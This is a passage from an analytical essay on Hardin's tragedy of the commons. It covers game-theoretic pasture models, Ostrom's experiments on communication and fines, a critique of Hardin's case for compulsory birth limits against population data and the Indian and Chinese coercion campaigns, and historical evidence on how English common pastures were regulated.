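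Dasgupta notes that the herdsmen no longer have a dominant strategy once the value of an animal depends on how many there are. In the example, an owner finds his best herd size by subtracting the number of animals the others have from 80 and halving the result. If the others have 40, he should keep 20. If they have 60, he should keep 10, and if they have 80, he should keep none.

The dilemma returns if the owners have only two options. Suppose two owners must each keep either 20 or 27 animals. If both keep 20, they earn 800 each, and if both keep 27, they earn 702 each. If they choose differently, the one with 27 earns 891 and the other 660. Each therefore does better with 27 whatever the other does. So the prisoner's dilemma is a good model of the temptation to take too much, but it can't be used to predict how much people will take, and no part of it represents the grass.

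The pasture example also explains why one person's restraint achieves little. If one of two owners removes some animals, the other does best to replace half of them. With nine owners, the other eight together replace eight-ninths. With open access, newcomers can replace them all, and Karpoff calls self-sacrifice in an open fishery noble but futile. Hardin also distrusted individual restraint, and the economics supports him on this point.

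Unlike the prisoners, the herdsmen meet again every year. Suppose three owners agree to keep 40 animals between them and earn 533 each. One of them could cheat by keeping about 27 and earn 711 that year. If the others then gave up on the agreement and all three went back to 20 animals each, he would earn 400 a year from then on. Gaining 178 once and losing 133 every year afterwards is a bad bargain for anyone who expects to stay and cares about more than the next year or two. Dasgupta shows that agreements of this kind can hold when people give enough weight to the future. He also stresses that distrust can sustain itself in the same way, because cheating is sensible if everyone expects the others to cheat.

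### What Hardin's herdsmen never do

Hardin did not spell out several of the assumptions behind his story. Anyone may bring cattle to the pasture, so the herdsmen cannot keep newcomers from taking whatever grass they save. The herdsmen have no rules, not even a limit on how many animals each may graze, and they never discuss the state of the grass. Frischmann and colleagues object that Hardin ruled out cooperation by assumption.

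Each herdsman also counts only his own gains and losses, an assumption that affects the result a good deal. If the nine owners in the example gave a neighbour's loss just a quarter of the weight they gave their own, they would keep 60 animals instead of 72 and earn 1,200 between them instead of 576. Most people probably care about their neighbours to some extent, but relying on this is risky. The economist C. Ford Runge argued in the 1980s that people in poor villages live so closely together that they can take each other at their word. Dasgupta calls this "a pleasant assumption, not much more". He thinks villagers may keep their promises because they fear the consequences of breaking them. He also thinks Runge's view cannot explain why cooperation has broken down in so many places in recent decades.

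In standard game theory, talking does not change the outcome of a situation like this. Three owners may promise to keep 40 animals between them, but if nobody enforces the promise and they will not meet again, each still does better by breaking it. The same holds if they will meet a known number of times. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

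### Eight people and two markets

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, tested this prediction at Indiana University with James Walker and Roy Gardner. They compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another and groups that could do both in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1991). Ostrom gives the design and the results in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999).

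Eight people sat at computer terminals and played 20 to 30 rounds. They knew the session would last no more than two hours. In each round they received either 10 or 25 tokens apiece and divided them between two markets. A token in the safe market earned 5 cents. A token in the shared market earned 23 − *X*/4 cents, where *X* was the number of tokens the whole group put there. The experimenters gave everyone the formula and a table of returns, and did not mention fish or cattle.

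This setup has the same structure as the pasture. The group's gain over leaving everything in the safe market is largest when it invests 36 tokens in the shared market, and falls to zero at 72. Eight people who each look after only themselves should invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in all, which would give them about 40% of the largest possible gain. The table shows the actual gains as percentages of that maximum.

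| What the group could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talking | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | – |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | – |
| Fine one another, no talking | 25 | 39% | improvement wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own fines and investments | 25 | 93% | not given |
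| Have the same chance but reach no agreement | 25 | 56% | not given |

When people did not talk to each other, they overused the shared market, as Hardin would have expected. Groups with 10 tokens each came very close to the predicted result. Groups with 25 each did much worse than predicted and would have earned slightly more by ignoring the shared market. Few individuals invested the predicted 8 tokens. People tended to invest more and more until returns fell sharply, cut back, and then start again. In 1997 the researcher Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and they produced the same cycles, so people can overuse a resource without making the herdsman's calculation.

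Talking made a large difference, although the players could not enforce their agreements. After the first ten rounds, they left their terminals before each round to discuss face to face what to do. They still made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. Players broke their agreement 19 times out of 368 in the 10-token groups and 13% of the time in the 25-token groups, where they had more to gain by cheating. When the total was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and remarks like this were often enough to make cheats return to the agreement.

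Fines were less useful when players could not talk. A player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. A selfish player should never do this, since he pays the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit, but players did it often. They mostly fined people who had invested too much, though some players who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on low investors they suspected of fining them. The cost of the fining used up what the group had gained. A single discussion beforehand raised the return to 69%, even after those costs.

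The best results came from groups that set their own fines. Four of the six groups given this chance used it, and their members broke the agreement only 4% of the time, against 42% in the other two. This comparison is weaker than the others because there were only six groups, and people who could agree on a system of fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Later experiments had similar results. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a version by Ostrom and researchers at Arizona State and Indiana in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Talking helped more than penalties did. But *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) points out that most studies that built on the Indiana work used the version with fewer tokens. Talking solved almost the whole problem in that version, so the later literature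 may make cooperation look easier than it is.

### From students to herdsmen

These experiments are good evidence about cause and effect because the experimenters could change one thing and keep the rest the same. When a group went from 37% of the possible gain to nearly all of it after its members started talking, talking was very probably the reason. This refutes the general claim that people who share a resource cannot limit themselves unless forced to. The experiments also support Hardin's pessimism about people who cannot communicate.

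The experiments did not test ruin, because the shared market paid by the same formula in every round. Players who had overused it could start afresh a minute later, which herdsmen on bare soil cannot do. The experiments did not test open access either, since no ninth player could join and take what the other eight had saved. The players all had the same number of tokens, knew exactly how the resource behaved and were playing for less than a dollar a round. Eight people can also talk face to face, which is much harder for the thousands who might use an ocean.

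Researchers have therefore taken such games to people who depend on shared resources. *Taking experiments to the field in indigenous communities* (2013) reports on games in eight communities in India with long traditions of shared norms and trust, and argues that the laboratory results need more such testing before anyone generalises from them. In 2008 Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt compared how much fishermen on a Brazilian lake contributed in a cooperation game with the kind of nets they used at work. Those who contributed more used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. This is some reason to think that behaviour in the games reflects behaviour outside them.

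Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a version about harvesting trees with more than 200 forest users in rural Colombia, and they behaved much as students had. In a related study in 2000, he and two colleagues let the players in five villages talk to each other. In five other villages, the researchers limited each player to the ideal amount of time in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. The villagers under this rule took more from the forest than those who could only talk.

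## The argument for compulsory limits on births

Hardin wanted to show that people have no right to decide how many children to have, and that society should limit births by compulsion. The pasture was one step in that argument, and the others concern welfare, heredity and majority rule. His conclusion also depends on a forecast that can now be checked against almost sixty years of population figures.

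### From a finite world to compulsion

Hardin did not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. The world is finite, so population growth has to stop at some point.
2. In a welfare state, parents bear only part of the cost of their children, and other people bear the rest.
3. Everyone who is born has an equal claim on what the society shares.
4. Parents in this position, if they are free to choose, will have more children than the world can support.
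5. Appeals to conscience cannot prevent this, and over the generations they make it worse.
6. So society must limit births by compulsion, and nobody can have a right to choose the size of their family.

Hardin illustrated the effect of welfare by comparing people with birds. The ornithologist David Lack had found that birds that have too many young cannot feed them all and leave fewer descendants. Human families escape this check because society will not let their young starve, so Hardin concluded that the freedom to have children had to end.

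Strictly, Hardin objected to combining free choice over births with an equal claim for everyone born. A society could also avoid this combination by keeping free choice and denying the equal claim, which is closer to his later position on food aid and immigration. Lloyd had reasoned similarly about shared costs and still supported poor relief.

The fourth step is the weakest. Sharing the cost of something encourages people to want more of it, but does not determine how much more. Even on a crowded pasture, herdsmen eventually stop adding cattle. Parents still provide much of the money and time needed to raise a child, and Hardin gave no evidence about whether they would stop at two children or six.

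Hardin's own remark that the fastest-growing populations were, in general, the most miserable counts against him, because most of those people lived in countries with hardly any welfare state. The pattern has lasted. Women in Africa now have 3.89 children on average and women in Europe 1.41, according to UN estimates in *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, INED. Europe is richer as well as more generous with welfare, so the comparison doesn't prove that welfare reduces births, but it does show that people can share the cost of children and still have few of them. Singapore is deliberately sharing that cost to encourage births. According to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the government set aside almost S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in 2026, after fertility had fallen from 1.24 to 0.87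 in a decade.

The world is finite, but how near the limit is remains an open question. Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, finds that the supply of natural resources is not an important influence on living standards today. The atmosphere is a harder case because people can still pollute it without paying, but Kuruc finds that current birth rates will have almost no effect on emissions this century.

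### The right that thirty governments affirmed

Hardin wrote that some thirty nations had agreed in late 1967 that decisions about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". He said that denying this right made him as uncomfortable as someone in seventeenth-century Salem who denied that witches were real. He also said that anyone who loved the truth had to deny the validity of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

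The governments Hardin was attacking shared his alarm. Birke (2018), in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*, traces the agreement to John D. Rockefeller III, whose Population Council was a leading private promoter of birth control. Rockefeller persuaded thirty heads of state or government to sign the *Statement on Population by World Leaders*, which says that unplanned population growth "threatens the world" and calls the opportunity to decide the number and spacing of one's children "a basic human right". Neither the statement nor the Universal Declaration contains the sentence Hardin quoted, which his footnote credits to U Thant, the UN secretary-general. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration gives adults the right to marry and found a family, and Birke finds that its drafters never discussed population growth.

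The signatories believed that most parents wanted to plan their families but lacked the knowledge and means to do so. If so, a right to choose would reduce births. Hardin expected free choice to keep births too high. They disagreed about what parents would do, which could be tested.

The right was also less absolute than Hardin suggested. In May 1968, a month before he spoke in Utah, a UN conference in Tehran resolved that couples could decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have. Officials who favoured limits stressed the word "responsibly". In December 1969, the General Assembly came closer to the position Hardin opposed when it declared that parents have an "exclusive right" to decide, according to UNFPA's *General Assembly declares parents have exclusive right set family size*, but it kept the words "freely and responsibly". A UN symposium in Amsterdam in 1974 could not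 agree on whether a state could cap family size.

### Whether conscience eliminates itself

Hardin argued that appeals for small families breed conscience out of the population, an idea he took from Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist. The argument assumes that children take after their parents, but it did not matter to Hardin whether the trait passed through genes or upbringing. He extended the argument to every appeal for self-restraint in a commons, which would include asking an AI developer to slow down alone.

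Suppose that 90 people out of 100 heed the appeal and have two children per couple, and the other 10 have three. Suppose also that people marry within their own group and that every child grows up to have as many children as its parents did. The first group stays at 90. The second grows by half each generation, so it has 76 people after five generations, or 46% of the population, and 114 after six, which makes it the majority.

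Now suppose that some children of large families have only two children themselves, while nobody switches the other way. If a share *p* of the children of large families keep their parents' habit, the size of the large-family group changes by a factor of 1.5*p* per generation.

| Children who keep the large-family habit | Group's share after six generations | Total population by then | Group's share in the long run |
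|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 204 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 172 | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 150 | 40% |
| 60% | 4% | 123 | nearly 0% |

The group never becomes a majority unless more than five-sixths of its children keep the habit. If fewer than two-thirds do, it shrinks, even though its members still have three children per couple. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) state that a high-fertility group that people can leave but not join declines if the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of them who keep the trait, is less than one. In their example with movement both ways, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and pass on the trait to 80% of them, while low-fertility women have 0.33 and pass on theirs to 75%. This population dies out even though mothers and daughters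 closely resemble each other in fertility.

People's family sizes resemble their parents' much less in reality than in Hardin's argument. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with having about 4% more children. At that rate, if people from two-child families had two children on average, people from three-child families would have 2.08. The link can also weaken over time. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, found that in France it was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for those born in the 1960s.

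Darwin's idea still has defenders. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite studies of twins and families which suggest that genes account for 20 to 40% of the variation in family size in modern societies. When they put a figure of 30% into the UN's forecasting model, projected world fertility at the end of this century rose from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman, and the projected population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes another model, in which low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

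These models show that selection could eventually raise birth rates, but so far other influences have been much stronger. World fertility is already about as low as Collins and Page expected in the 2090s. Their model predicts that European fertility will rise to 2.46 by then, but actual fertility there is now falling further below two. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could make their forecast wrong.

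Selection also gives no reason for haste. Darwin thought it might take "hundreds of generations", or thousands of years. Hardin quoted that remark but still ended his essay by urging people to give up the freedom to breed "very soon".

Hardin also objected to appeals for a reason that does not depend on heredity. He argued that a person who hears a plea for restraint hears two messages. If he refuses, people will openly condemn him as irresponsible, and if he complies, they will secretly think him a simpleton who stands aside while others help themselves. Hardin called this a "double bind", a term he borrowed from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. The term fairly describes a lone volunteer's position, but it fits less well when people can see or discuss what the others are doing, as the players in Ostrom's experiments could.

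### Who agrees to mutual coercion

Hardin proposed rules that bind everyone instead of appeals to conscience. He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that society stops him with a law because appealing to his sense of responsibility would not be enough. Parking meters are a gentler method, since they let a driver stay as long as he likes but make staying increasingly expensive. Hardin said an advertising man might call this persuasion, but he preferred the more candid word "coercion". People grumble about taxes but support them because they know that voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience.

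The best part of the argument is that someone who would ignore an appeal may still vote for a rule, because the rule restrains his neighbours too. In 1998 Hardin said that he might like to rob banks but was not willing to let anyone else do it, so he and most other people accepted a law against it.

The examples work because the rule both restricts and helps almost everyone. A driver who pays the meter today will be looking for a space tomorrow. Family size is different because people want different numbers of children. Suppose that 60 couples out of 100 want two children or fewer and 40 want three or more. A two-child limit would pass by 60 votes to 40, and the 60 would give up nothing they wanted. Hardin's formula, coercion agreed to "by the majority of the people affected", permits this, and would also permit a majority to set the limit at one.

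He also did not say who counts as affected. If the shared resource is the whole world, the voters might be everyone alive, but only national governments could enforce a limit. The essay does not specify how many children a couple could have, whether a family could pay to exceed the limit as a driver pays a parking meter, or what officials would do about a pregnancy that broke the rule. These details determine how coercive the policy would be. A tax on third children would leave rich couples fairly free to have a third child and might make it impossible for poor couples, while compulsory sterilisation would override the choice for both.

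Minorities had particular reason to worry. Hardin asked how a welfare state should deal with "the family, the religion, the race, or the class" that adopts "overbreeding" to gain power, but he named no such group and gave no evidence that one existed. A large family may belong to a group without being part of its strategy, yet Hardin's formula would allow a majority that suspects a strategy to vote for limits aimed at that group.

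Hardin also conceded that private property is unjust, complaining that wealth does not follow biology. If people are to inherit unequally, he wrote, those "biologically more fit to be the custodians of property and power" should inherit more, but as things stand "an idiot can inherit millions". He was arguing that society tolerates unjust arrangements when the alternative is ruin. Neither that point nor his case for limiting births requires ranking people by biological fitness, but the remark matters to anyone deciding how far to trust his idea of a fair limit. His support for eugenics went well beyond this passage.

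### Births since 1968

When the essay appeared in 1968, the world had about 3.5 billion people and its population was growing by roughly 2% a year. Two years later, Preston (1970), in *World Population*, told fisheries scientists that little disagreement remained about whether the current rate of population growth was undesirable.

Hardin was right that population growth was far from over. The world now has 8.3 billion people. INED gives a growth rate of 0.83%, less than half the rate of 1968, but because the population is so much larger, it still grows by nearly 70 million people a year, about as many as in 1968.

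Births per woman have fallen much faster than Hardin thought possible without compulsion. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, which compiles UN figures, puts the average at about 5.3 in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026. The ruin he predicted has not come. Life expectancy at birth has risen from 46 years in 1950 to almost 74 now.

The UN's latest full projections, published in 2024, have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in 2084 (Buchholz, *Global population growth is slowing*, 2026). In an August 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that it will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). They also estimate that world fertility may have dropped below replacement level this year, for the first time in history. Replacement level is the number of births per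 woman that keeps a population steady in the long run, about 2.1 where few people die young and slightly more for the world as a whole. In both forecasts, growth stops this century without a worldwide limit on births.

Hardin wrote that no prosperous population had kept its growth rate at zero for any length of time, and he took this as proof that no culture had solved the population problem. By 2024, population had peaked in 63 countries and areas, including Germany and Japan, according to UN figures reported by Scoop.

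It is harder to say how much of the fall in births happened without compulsion, because China and India account for much of it and both used force. Population figures give a rough lower bound. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports a UN count of 131 countries and areas with fertility below 2.1, which together hold 68% of the world's people. China and India are both among them and hold about 35% of the world's people, so about a third of humanity lives in other low-fertility countries, most of which never set a legal limit on family size.

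The evidence from poorer countries is similar. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born in the early 1950s with women born up to the late 1980s in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in 46 of these countries. Few of their governments had compulsory limits, though some put pressure on women in other ways. According to Birke, programmes in Kenya did not disclose side effects, and clinics in the Philippines withheld contraceptives that staff considered less effective.

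None of this shows that appeals to conscience worked. Most couples who had two children were probably not making a sacrifice for the planet. They had better contraception, more schooling and less fear that a child would die, and many wanted small families for their own reasons. Hardin may have been right to distrust appeals, but he was wrong to treat compulsion as the only alternative. The leaders who signed Rockefeller's statement had a better idea than he did of what parents wanted.

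### Coercion in India and China

One of those leaders was Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India. In June 1975 her government declared a state of emergency, under which it jailed opponents, censored the press and put off elections. Birke puts the number of forced sterilisations during the emergency at 8.1 million. Government employees who refused could lose their jobs. In 1976 Gandhi defended the programme at a medical conference, saying that "some personal rights have to be kept in abeyance" for the sake of the nation's right to live and to progress.

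Her argument resembles Hardin's, but there is no good evidence that she took it from him. India had made slower population growth a goal of its first five-year plan in 1951. In 1959 its deputy foreign minister, Lakshmi Menon, said that parents had "no right to throw an indefinite number of children" on the care of the state. Hardin made much the same complaint in *Science* nine years later.

The village of Uttawar, in the northern state of Haryana, shows how the programme could affect a minority. Most of its people were Meo Muslims. At three in the morning on 6 November 1976, police with loudspeakers ordered the men out of their homes. The police gathered about 400 men at the bus stop, then broke into houses to look for more. Officials sterilised over 800 men in the operation.

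A defender of Hardin could correctly reply that none of this was mutual coercion, since nobody had voted for it. But Indians did vote soon afterwards, in March 1977, and Gandhi's party fell from 352 seats to 154. Birke counts the sterilisations among the reasons. Voters were also judging the emergency itself, so the election was not a clean referendum on birth control. It is still the nearest thing to a test of whether the people affected would agree to compulsion, and the result suggests they would not.

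Most of the fall in Indian fertility came over the decades after the mass round-ups had stopped. Women were having about five children each in the mid-1970s, and the average is now below replacement level. Arenberg and colleagues divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town or a village, and births fell in every group. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that some religion or class would go on having large families to outnumber the rest. The later decline was not entirely free of pressure, because officials still worked to sterilisation targets into the 1990s.

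China kept up compulsion for much longer. Its one-child policy began around 1980 and lasted until the end of 2015, with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Banner likens Hardin's proposal to this policy, without suggesting that the essay influenced it. Fertility had already dropped from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to below three by 1979, while the government campaigned for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, often with heavy pressure from local officials. So the largest fall came before the one-child limit, although not all of it was voluntary.

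China's one-child policy probably prevented some births in the 1980s and 1990s, especially in the countryside, where couples wanted more than one child. The number is uncertain, because fertility also fell far below replacement in South Korea, which had no such law. The harm to the sex ratio is clearer. Many parents who could have only one child wanted a son, and *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission* notes that significantly more boys than girls were born under the policy. The resulting shortage of women also reduced births in the next generation.

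China has since allowed couples two children and then three, and now encourages them to have more. But its fertility rate has fallen below 1.4 children per woman, and its population is shrinking.

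## How English common pastures were regulated and whether they collapsed

Most English common pastures had rules about who could graze animals there and how many. Villagers enforced such rules for centuries, and commons usually ended because they were enclosed, not because the grass was exhausted. This is strong evidence against Hardin's claim that a shared pasture is bound to be ruined, but weaker evidence against Lloyd, because a crowded and unproductive pasture like the one he described can last a very long time.

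Defenders of the commons make three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. Historians have established the first, that people regulated the commons, beyond serious doubt. The second, that the commons lasted, is true of many, though nobody knows how large a share. Historians still disagree about the third, that the commons were efficient or fair.

### Who could graze a common

A common right entitled a person to use land that he neither owned nor rented, usually for grazing. *Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) describes three main kinds of land with such rights. The common, or waste, was permanent rough grazing on grassland, heath, fen or moor. It belonged to the lord of the manor, the estate that included the village. In the arable fields, farmers grew crops on their own strips, but after the harvest everyone with common rights could send in animals to eat the stubble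 and weeds. Hay meadows opened in the same way once the owners had cut the hay.

People held common rights because they had land in the arable fields or occupied a house that carried those rights, not simply because they lived in the village. In 1670 the court at Bausley, on the Welsh border, ordered that no inhabitant without a right of common should turn out any animal there. *Co-operation and conflict* (Healey, 2015) collects many such cases from 1500 to 1700. Most English commons were therefore common property rather than open access.

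Very little land was open to everybody. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, used land belonging to charities as a sample of the whole country. They estimate that 27% of England was common in 1600, and that most of it had stints that shut out people without property rights. Waste that the landless poor could use made up only 4% of the country, and most of it was low-quality land. Other historians think there was much more common land. Healey cites estimates that about half of England was common in 1500 and that landowners enclosed at least 28% of the country between 1600 and 1760. The enclosure estimate is incompatible with Clark and Clark's figure for 1600, since enclosure on that scale would have used up all the common land and left none for Parliament's thousands of later enclosure acts.

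The best evidence about labourers' access to common land comes from villages in the south-east Midlands. Shaw-Taylor found that 53 houses in Weston Turville, Buckinghamshire, had common rights in 1798. Each entitled its occupier to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Farmers rented 69% of these houses, and some held as many as five. Labourers made up 64% of the men in the village, but more than 80% of labouring households had no such house. Shaw-Taylor concludes from several similar villages that about 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land at the end of the eighteenth century. This makes Lloyd's comparison of the labour market with a common odd, because any labourer's child could enter the labour market but few could have put a cow on the common.

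More labourers may have had rights in earlier centuries, but Shaw-Taylor knows of no positive evidence that they did. Healey thinks most people in areas with commons had some form of access between 1500 and 1700, though he accepts that the valuable grazing rights may have been quite restricted. Both can be right, since a family might cut peat, gather firewood or pick up fallen grain after the harvest without having the right to graze a cow on the common.

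### The winter rule, the stint and the pound

Manor courts regulated most commons. They registered land transfers, settled disputes and made by-laws. They could sit every three weeks but usually met less often. All tenants were supposed to attend, but the officers and a jury of 12 to 16 tenants made the main decisions. Nearly all the jurors were men, and they probably had larger holdings than average.

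The courts used two main rules to limit grazing. Under the older one, which lawyers called levancy and couchancy, a person could graze only as many animals as his own holding could feed through the winter. A farmer with hay for twelve cattle could put twelve on the common in summer. This stopped big graziers who owned animals in several manors from moving them all onto one common, especially where the village also banned imported hay. But the rule favoured large farms, and it set no total for the pasture. If every farmer grew more hay, more animals could graze in summer even though the common had no more grass.

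A stint directly fixed the number of animals each commoner could graze. Shaw-Taylor gives typical allowances of two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep for a cottage, and one cow for every thirty acres in the open fields as an example for landholders. In the more intensely farmed south, stints gradually replaced the winter rule. According to Healey, a 1591 survey of the Duchy of Lancaster's southern estates recorded grazing customs in 29 manors. Stints were the only limit in 21, and three more had stints for sheep but not for cattle. The remaining five had no stints, but they were forest manors, where commons were larger and there was less need to count animals.

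Grazing described as "without stint" could still be limited. Tenants at Romsey Extra in Hampshire claimed unstinted grazing in 1671, but Healey compared similar lists from the time and found that the winter rule applied.

Stints had other causes besides a shortage of grass. In *Stints and sustainability*, Winchester and Straughton (2010) trace some stints in the northern uplands to private forest pastures where people had paid to graze their animals.

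Officers patrolled the commons. The court of Castlerigg and Derwentwater in Cumberland had 22 of them in 1590, including two who dealt with pigs and four who watched the peat mosses. An officer who found an animal grazing illegally could drive it to the pound, a pen where it stayed until the owner paid. At Ingleton in the Yorkshire Pennines, the charge in 1821 was a shilling for a horse or cow and sixpence for a sheep (Winchester and Straughton, 2007, *Ingleton*). Courts also imposed fines, such as 3s 4d at Iwerne Minster in Dorset in 1565 for putting pigs on the common before the harvest.

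Some people resisted. In 1621 William Harding of Broughton Gifford in Wiltshire refused to account for his sheep, and the overseers had to use force to impound them. In 1576 a Westmorland man named Richard Sheppard attacked someone with a long piked staff for trying to drive his sheep off a disputed hillside.

These courts combined discussion with fines that the users set themselves, the pairing that worked best in Ostrom's experiments. Unlike in the experiments, richer tenants had more say than everyone else.

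### Eight hundred sheep on Scales Moor

Scales Moor, a limestone upland in Ingleton parish, has one of the better-documented stints. The graziers drew up an agreement in 1810, but it failed when they disputed one another's rights. They made a more formal one in 1842, nine years after Lloyd published his lectures. Winchester and Straughton report that a valuer and the commoners calculated that the moor could support 800 sheep and divided the grazing accordingly. At the moor's present size of about 414 hectares, that is roughly two sheep per hectare.

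The graziers measured their rights in cattlegates. One cattlegate allowed a farmer to graze five black-faced Scotch sheep or four white-faced lowland sheep, a difference that reflected each breed's effect on the pasture. If all 800 sheep were black-faced, they would take up 160 cattlegates. A farmer with eight cattlegates would then have a twentieth of the grazing, and could send out 40 black-faced sheep or 32 white-faced ones.

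Suppose he wants to add ten black-faced sheep, bringing his flock on the moor to 50. On Hardin's pasture he would add them, and his neighbours would suffer most of the damage to the grazing. Under the stint he needs two more cattlegates. If he buys or rents them from a neighbour who was using them in full, that neighbour has to take ten sheep off the moor, and the total remains 800. Farmers in the area did trade such rights. Tenants of Newby, a manor next to Ingleton, were already transferring cattlegates separately from their farms in 1609. A stint could thus become property separate from the farm, much like the tradable catch quotas in some modern fisheries.

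A stint works well only if it sets the right total number of animals. In the earlier numerical example, a limit of 60 animals would have protected the grass but given up a quarter of the possible profit, and a limit of 90 would have had no effect because the owners would have stopped before reaching it. Some graziers near Scales Moor adjusted their totals. A survey of 1683 found that the Newby tenants could raise or lower their stints from year to year without the lord's consent. By 1828, four of the old sheep rights on a pasture called Sulber were worth only three new ones. This would have cut the flock by a quarter if the pasture had been fully stocked.

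The 1842 agreement led to a more stable period on Scales Moor. The holders met every year to appoint a shepherd, arrange repairs and decide when to close the moor to grazing. Their surviving minute books cover 1884 to 1991, with a short gap. The moor is still a registered common.

### The historians' replies to Hardin

In *No Tragedy on the Commons*, one of the best-known direct replies to Hardin, the political scientist Susan Jane Buck Cox (1985) pointed out that only people with an inherited or granted right could use an English common. She concluded that the system was not inherently flawed and had "succeeded in its time". In a passage quoted by the Hampton Institute, she called the commons "a triumph" that had lasted for hundreds of years and perhaps thousands, though she conceded that no written records prove the longer period.

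In *Customs in Common* (1991), the historian E. P. Thompson wrote that Hardin had overlooked "that commoners were not without commonsense". Simon Fairlie quotes the remark in The Land (2009), a campaigning magazine that favours common ownership. In *Commoners* (1993), a more detailed study of the eighteenth century, Jeanette Neeson found villages that were still revising and enforcing their grazing rules in the decades before enclosure. She argued that common rights had helped many small farmers and cottagers make a living.

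Winchester and Straughton's research on the uplands belongs to a project that also produced the book *Contested Common Land*. Their work is useful because they follow particular commons, such as Scales Moor, over several centuries, so they can report failed agreements as well as successful ones.

*The Management of Common Land in North West Europe, c. 1500–1850*, edited by De Moor, Shaw-Taylor and Warde (2002), collects studies of several countries that address the same questions, including who used the commons and how well managers ran them. The editors concluded that historians should give up the tragedy as a model for the commons, but they also called for more detailed and comparative research.

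| Work | Main evidence | Places | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | published histories | England | Middle Ages to the nineteenth century |
| Thompson | law cases, local customs, protests | England | mostly the eighteenth century |
| Neeson | village by-laws, tax and enclosure records | mainly Northamptonshire | 1700–1820 |
| Winchester and Straughton, with colleagues | court records, stinting agreements, minute books, interviews | Lake District, Yorkshire Pennines, mid-Wales, Norfolk | about 1600 to the present |
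| De Moor and colleagues | regional studies | England, France, the Low Countries, Sweden, Germany | about 1500–1850 |

By-laws are good evidence that people regulated a common, but they do not show how many animals were on it. Account books can come closer, because they record what people paid or spent. De Moor (2009), in *Avoiding Tragedies*, used them to study a common in eighteenth-century Flanders, and judged it by whether it preserved the resource, used it efficiently and met its members' needs. She concluded that such commons were well regulated and aimed at sustainable use. Similar studies of more commons would test Hardin's claim better than collecting more by-laws.

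### The Middle Ages and Lloyd's day

Lloyd was asking about the commons of 1832, although readers often take Hardin's pasture for a medieval one. Commons could have been managed well in 1300 and badly in 1832, so evidence from one period does not prove how well the system worked in the other.

Much of the medieval evidence concerns disputes. Dyer, in *Conflict in the landscape*, examines 21 occasions between 1221 and 1348 when people tore down banks, hedges or fences in defence of common rights. The people involved were mostly respectable villagers, and the law allowed them to remove an illegal enclosure if they acted at once. Only one incident took place in open-field country, where villages regulated their land strictly. Most of the others were in woodland, marsh or moorland.

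At least ten of the 21 disputes involved people from more than one village. Tenants of a single manor could settle quarrels in their own court, but no single lord or court made the rules for a pasture that several villages shared. This fits the economists' view that trouble arises where nobody has clear authority over a resource. But these disputes were about fences, and the records contain little about overgrazing.

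Manor courts also handled more routine problems. *Waifs and strays*, a study of late medieval England, describes how lords and tenants worked together through the courts to deal with stray livestock, which could destroy a neighbour's crop.

By Lloyd's time, some of these courts were in decline. Winchester and Straughton found that juries at Newby had shrunk to as few as four or five people in the nineteenth century, and that the court had repeatedly fined tenants for failing to attend. The Newby records from 1739 onwards seem to contain only one case of overstocking, in 1811, when the offender had to pay almost two pounds. Nearly everyone may have kept to the limits, or the court may have stopped counting animals. At Ingleton, the court went on appointing someone to impound strays, but there is no obvious record of anyone checking how many animals the rightful users had.

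A pasture could still be managed where the court was weak. On the higher land at Newby, the farmers who shared each pasture had long made their own arrangements, and Winchester and Straughton think these probably continued regardless of the court.

Lloyd could therefore have seen neglected commons even if earlier generations had run them well. But he compared them with the enclosed fields next door, which may have had different soil. At Newby, farmers had walled off the better grass on the lower slopes for their cattle and left the heath above to the sheep. Both sides of the wall were shared land, but the upper side would have looked bare next to the greener pasture below, whatever the stocking rules were.

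### Overstocking and damaged ground

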